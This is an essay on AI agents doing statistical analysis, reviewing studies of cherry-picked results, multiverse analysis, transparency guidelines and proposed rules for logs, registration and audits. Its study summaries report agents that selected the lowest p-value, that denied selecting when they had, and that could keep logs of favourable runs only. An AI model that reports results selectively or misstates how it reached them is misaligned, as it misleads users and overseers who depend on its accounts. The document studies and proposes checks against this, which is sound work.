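Some agents reported a strong relationship even in the shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues read these analyses and found that some agents had misunderstood statistical significance, while others had tried several tests and based their answer on the lowest p-value. The second group clearly reported selectively, because the records show that they tried several tests, and shuffling had removed any real relationship from the data.

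Shuffling every column also removes the normal relationships among the explanatory variables, so the data may look odd enough to make an agent cautious. The overlap would then be lower than with realistic data, and the check would be too easy to pass. Simonsohn and colleagues' joint test avoids this by shuffling only the variable of interest.

Asking an agent to estimate how stable a conclusion is was a poor substitute for reanalyzing the data. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reasonable reanalyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at only .34 on real data and .18 on shuffled data.

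## Proposals to require these analyses of AI-generated work

Several researchers who ran these experiments and audits also propose how journals and analysts should use the methods. Their proposals differ in who does the extra work and when.

The broadest proposal comes from Bertran and colleagues, who argue in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that specification curves and multiverse reporting should accompany any AI-generated analysis, and that analysts should publish their exact prompts as well as their code and data. They say defensible analyses are now so easy to produce that anyone can keep generating them until a convenient one turns up. They extend the argument to people who only use an AI coding assistant, because asking an assistant to find supporting evidence resembles the instructions that steered the agents in their study. The case for publishing prompts, which can warn readers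 to be careful with a result, has since become stronger. Gunsilius and colleagues asked newer models for "one compelling, defensible finding" from simulated data with no real effects. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time.

Miao and colleagues would have reviewers run Agentic Bootstrap on a paper's data and question under a fixed protocol, so its authors couldn't choose the comparison. Miao and colleagues would use the same approach for other choices, such as which benchmarks to report when evaluating an AI model.

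Gao and Xiao suggest starting with voluntary audits, in which authors audit their own paper before submitting it. If an alternative changed the conclusion, they would either explain why it is wrong for their setting or say that the conclusion depends on the choice. Later, editors could start audits themselves, alongside the usual referee reports. Gao and Xiao also want authors to list the important alternatives they considered but did not use, with a brief reason for each. This requires no extra computing.

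None of these is a draft regulation. Bertran and colleagues call for a "transparency norm" and do not say who would enforce it.

### What guidelines and journals require now

Many journals base their rules on the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, first published in 2015. More than 5,000 journals and organisations signed up in support of that version. Grant, Corker and colleagues (2026), in *TOP 2025*, describe the current one, which has three parts:

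- *Research practices.* There are seven: registering the study, sharing the protocol, sharing the analysis plan, following a reporting guideline, and sharing materials, data and code. A journal can ask authors to disclose whether they did each one, require them to do it, or have an independent party certify that they did it properly.
- *Verification practices.* An independent party checks that the results can be reproduced, or that the authors have not reported them selectively.
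- *Verification studies.* These are replications, many-analyst studies, multiverse analyses and registered reports, which a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before the research takes place.

Multiverse analysis is new in this version of the guidelines. Institutions may encourage, reward or require it, but the guidelines are not binding. Grant and colleagues describe them as an adaptable framework, not a universal mandate. *Announcing a New Resource for Journals and Publishers* (Mellor, 2026) presents more detailed instructions from the Center for Open Science, which maintains the guidelines. The three levels of disclosing, sharing and certifying apply only to the seven research practices, which don't include multiverse analysis.

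The results transparency check is more relevant to cherry-picking than the entry on multiverse analysis, because it provides evidence about selective reporting rather than robustness. An independent person compares the registration, protocol and analysis plan with the final report, and checks that the report acknowledges any differences. This only works if there is a plan, and someone who gives an AI agent a data file and a one-line question usually hasn't written one.

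Journals' policies vary. Since January 2025, the management journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* (OBHDP) has required authors to confirm that they will follow Level 2 of the older guidelines, which requires a practice rather than just a statement about it. PsychOpen's *Open Science Practices* describes a psychology journal that screens every paper it publishes for how far it meets the eight standards of 2015, which don't include multiverse analysis. Gao and Xiao report that the journals of INFORMS, an association for operations research and management science, have moved unevenly towards requiring authors to share data and code. The leading economics and political science journals that Brodeur and colleagues studied already require this. A sharing requirement makes it much easier for other people to run a multiverse analysis, but it doesn't oblige authors to run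 one.

Funders can write any of the TOP practices into their grant conditions. In May 2026, the board that oversees the TOP guidelines was still preparing specific advice for funders.

Existing rules on AI mostly concern disclosure and peer review. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) summarises two of them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors issued guidance on disclosing AI use in 2023. The Committee on Publication Ethics says that reviewers and editors must not use generative AI to produce their reports or decisions, though they may use it for support if they disclose this. Authors can disclose that they used an AI tool without reporting how many analyses it ran. The Committee on Publication Ethics rule would restrict the proposals for audits during peer review, since an agent's audit would have to count as support for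 a human reviewer. Grant and colleagues expect the TOP guidelines may need revision once there is more agreement about AI.

### How well researchers do this already

No survey appears to have counted how often researchers publish multiverse analyses, or how many of these are good. On ordinary robustness checks, Short and colleagues cite a 2017 review of the footnotes in which sociologists describe them. Young and Holsteen, who conducted the review, found that the sociologists often had not clearly justified the alternatives they tried or chosen them systematically.

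Short and colleagues' guide explains what a good multiverse analysis involves. The researcher decides which stages of the work and which result to examine, defines the set of specifications, runs them, plots the results and interprets them. Most of the advice is about defining the set. The researcher has to judge whole combinations of options, because two options can each be reasonable but make no sense together, such as removing outliers aggressively from a small sample and then fitting a complicated model. A combination is defensible if it could survive peer review as the only analysis in the paper. Short and colleagues also tell researchers to record the combinations they reject and why.

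Defensible analyses are not always interchangeable. Psychologists commonly score a task either by the share of correct answers or by *d′*, an index that corrects for a tendency to favour one answer, but the two measure different things. Short and colleagues would include both in a study of why published results disagree, but only equivalent measures in a test of a single effect. The same paper can therefore have two legitimate sets of specifications, depending on the question.

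The guide also says there is no standard way to interpret the results yet. If a journal required only "a multiverse analysis", editors would have no agreed way to check whether authors had complied.

### Designing a rule

#### What triggers it

A rule that covered every AI-generated analysis would apply to a lot of research. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. Deciding which analyses count as AI-generated would also be hard, because an agent may write one line of code or run the whole project.

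Authors may also have a reason to understate what the agent did. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers rated papers that were identical except for the statement about AI use. There was no evidence that they penalized papers reporting only AI assistance. Some gave lower ratings to papers reporting that an agent had planned and run the experiments, and all of them gave lower ratings to papers reporting that AI had done all the work. A burdensome rule that applied only to AI-generated analyses would add to the incentive to hide the AI's role.

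A better rule would depend on the type of claim. It could cover any quantitative claim that rests on a data set, involves several defensible analytic choices and is likely to influence a publication, a policy or a large financial decision. It would apply to people and AI agents alike, so nobody could avoid it by hiding their use of an agent. Only work by AI agents would require a full log, because software can record it with almost no effort.

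#### Who chooses the specifications

Authors and critics can both choose a set of analyses that suits them. In *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions*, Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues (2025) propose crowdsourcing the set instead. They give step-by-step instructions and apply them to Semantic Priming Across Many Languages, a large project on how people respond to a word after seeing a related one.

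For the invented sales data, an organiser could ask ten analysts how they would measure the company's performance, without showing them any figures. Suppose all ten propose using the whole company, only one also proposes looking at each region, and several propose each start year and baseline. If the organiser includes every option that anyone proposed, the set has all 30 specifications. If the organiser includes only options that at least two analysts proposed, the set has just the ten specifications for the whole company. The highest result among these is 15.9%, so the reported 30% is not in the set.

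The voting threshold is therefore an analytic choice too, and a high one can exclude many decisions. In the immigration study by Breznau and colleagues, a threshold of three teams would have removed more than a third of the recorded decisions. Crowdsourcing makes it harder for one person with a stake in the result to shape the set, but it doesn't help if everyone in the field overlooks the same options.

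AI agents can suggest options much faster than a crowd, though they tend to suggest the same few. Gao and Xiao recommend combining suggestions from several models. In the cases they observed, when a model missed an important choice, its audit made the paper look more robust than it was. A standard checklist can also miss important choices. Balaji and colleagues cite an example from Bertran and colleagues' experiment in which a decision missing from the fixed list changed the conclusion.

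#### Registration and logs

Short and colleagues say that multiverse analyses still need preregistration, despite a common misconception, because researchers can drop specifications with unwelcome results. Their guide recommends registering the set of specifications, the reasons for choosing it and the plan for interpreting the results. Few templates exist for this, and the first was for brain imaging. A newer tool, SMART, guides researchers in any field through the decisions and documents their reasons.

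For an AI-generated analysis, the user could register the question, the set of specifications, the prompt, the model and the number of runs before the agent opens the data. TOP 2025 already treats the timing of registration relative to data access as something to certify. This timing is normally hard to establish with public data, but an agent's log can show when the agent first read the file. The log can't show whether the user had already looked at the data elsewhere.

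A user could also specify the whole analysis in the prompt, leaving the agent nothing to select. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that this would remove much of what makes agents useful. Registering a set of specifications is a compromise, since the agent can still explore as long as it reports the whole set.

The log should contain every message to the agent, the model version, the code, and every result the agent produced, including those from abandoned sessions. Miao and colleagues also recorded the agent's reason for trying each specification. Bertran and colleagues' auditor used such records to check that the reported numbers matched what the software had calculated.

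An agent's own statement cannot replace a log. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes selected strongly while claiming they had not. Some agents also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, but this did not fix the problem because they had decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

#### Checking and contesting

The authors, a referee or an independent certifier could do the checking. Independent certification is the most convincing, but Grant and colleagues note that it takes the most resources.

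Checks may also lose their value once authors can run them in advance. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) analyses this problem for automated screening, which has already reached economics. In August 2026 Refine, an AI referee that runs technical checks, announced partnerships with two leading publishers in the field. Suppose half of all papers are good, and a check passes 90% of the good ones and 40% of the weak ones. About 69% of the papers that pass are then good. If authors can run the check beforehand and easily fix whatever it flags without improving the research, every paper passes and the share of good ones falls to 50%.

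Authors could easily game a minimum survival rate by adjusting the set of specifications until they reached it. This is a good reason to follow Gao and Xiao's suggestion that an audit should give referees a few choices to think about, without recommending whether to accept or reject the paper.

Gao and Xiao also want authors to see an audit, correct its errors and respond to it before anyone publishes it with their names. They might dispute a calculation, the validity of an option or the choice of significance test. Rerunning the code will usually settle a dispute about a calculation. Experts may never agree on the other two, so a journal should publish the reply next to the audit. An accusation of selection would need more evidence than an audit provides, such as the logs or an earlier version of the analysis. Gao and Xiao also suggest repeating audits as methods improve, which could change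 the first finding.

### A disclosure for the 30% claim

Suppose the log shows that the assistant worked out 12 of the 30 growth figures before it chose one. Under such a rule, the company could publish this with the claim:

> Sales in the North rose 30% from 2020, its worst year, to 2024, from 80 to 104. Since 2019, sales have risen 4% in the North and 2% in the whole company. We compared five start years, three groupings of regions, and growth with and without subtracting our rival's growth. Of the 30 results, 30% is the highest, the median is 2%, and five are negative. We listed these alternatives after seeing the data. We asked an AI assistant once, "How is the company doing?", and it calculated 12 of the 30 figures before choosing this one. We attach the prompt, log and full table.

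Most of this disclosure is about robustness, and only the last few sentences help a reader judge whether somebody selected the figure. The disclosure also makes it obvious that 30% is a poor answer to the question. The assistant should have said that sales had risen 2% since 2019, then mentioned the North's recovery. A rule that let it keep the misleading headline and put the rest in a note would achieve little.

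For a manager who had asked only about the North's recovery, the first two sentences would be enough.

### Harder cases

*Quoted figures.* The rule would not apply when a chatbot repeats a figure such as "sales rose 30%" from a press release, because it has no data set to reanalyse. It can still name the source, the region and the start year, and say that it hasn't checked alternatives. If the chatbot read ten documents and quoted the most impressive figure, it reported selectively. A record of what it read would help to reveal this without a multiverse analysis.

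Gao and Xiao say that nobody should send unpublished data or manuscripts to commercial AI systems without suitable infrastructure and consent. The owner of the data could run the audit on its own computers and release only the results. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* describes a similar arrangement for manuscripts, in which language models run locally and authors receive notice before they submit.

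Even a table of results can reveal confidential information. The sales table shows that from 2019 to 2024 sales grew 4% in the North, 0% in the South and 2% in the two together. A competitor could work out that the regions had equal sales in 2019, because otherwise the combined growth would not be 2%. In such cases an independent person with access to the data could certify the full table, and the company could publish only the range of results and where its claim falls in that range.

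An agent that writes its own log can record only the favourable runs, so software outside its control should record every command and its output. An auditor has to look at which results the agent saw before it chose, and not just count the commands, because a single command can print all 30 growth figures. Without a trustworthy log, the auditor can replay the agent, as Gunsilius and colleagues did.

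A user could rerun the tool until satisfied with the result and report only that session. Neither the log of that session nor a replay of the agent would reveal the other runs. The tool's provider or the user's employer could keep a list of all sessions that opened the same file, but the user could get around this by switching to another tool or a personal account.

Registration would help more, because a user who has committed to 20 runs and to reporting the median gains nothing by picking the best one. But someone determined to cheat can do the 20 runs privately first and then register whatever worked, and no rule based on logs can prevent this.

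### The case against a mandate

One risk of requiring these analyses is that people will comply in appearance only, which Grant and colleagues warn that standards can encourage. The Center for Open Science used to give journals a cumulative score for their transparency policies but discontinued it, partly to discourage this kind of rating. A required specification curve could easily become another supplementary figure that few people read. An agent can plot hundreds of specifications in minutes, but checking whether they are sensible may take a reader an afternoon. Grant and colleagues also mention evidence that people may be using AI to produce large numbers of papers from public data. Under a mandate, each of those papers would also come with a plausible-looking multiverse analysis.

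False alarms are another problem. In the audit of cancer-registry papers, agents raised nearly three flags per paper, and most of the flags were probably mistaken. If a journal made such audits compulsory, authors would have to answer every flag, which would be easier for well-known researchers with assistants than for a doctoral student. Until somebody measures the false-alarm rate of audits like Gao and Xiao's, this is a strong argument against making them compulsory. It is a much weaker argument against requiring authors to publish prompts and logs, because that requirement doesn't depend on an agent's judgment.

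The most serious objection is that a mandate could displace careful thinking, which extends Auspurg's complaint about mechanical sets of regressions. A researcher with a precise estimand and a well-supported causal model may have only one defensible analysis. If journals still expected a large multiverse, she would have to add specifications she knows to be wrong, and readers might then doubt her finding because the results vary. Grant and colleagues make the related point that openness does not replace rigour, since researchers can be completely transparent about weak work.

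A rule could allow for this by accepting a single specification if the authors explain what rules out the alternatives. Editors would then have to judge the explanation, and authors who had cherry-picked their specification would try to use the same exemption.
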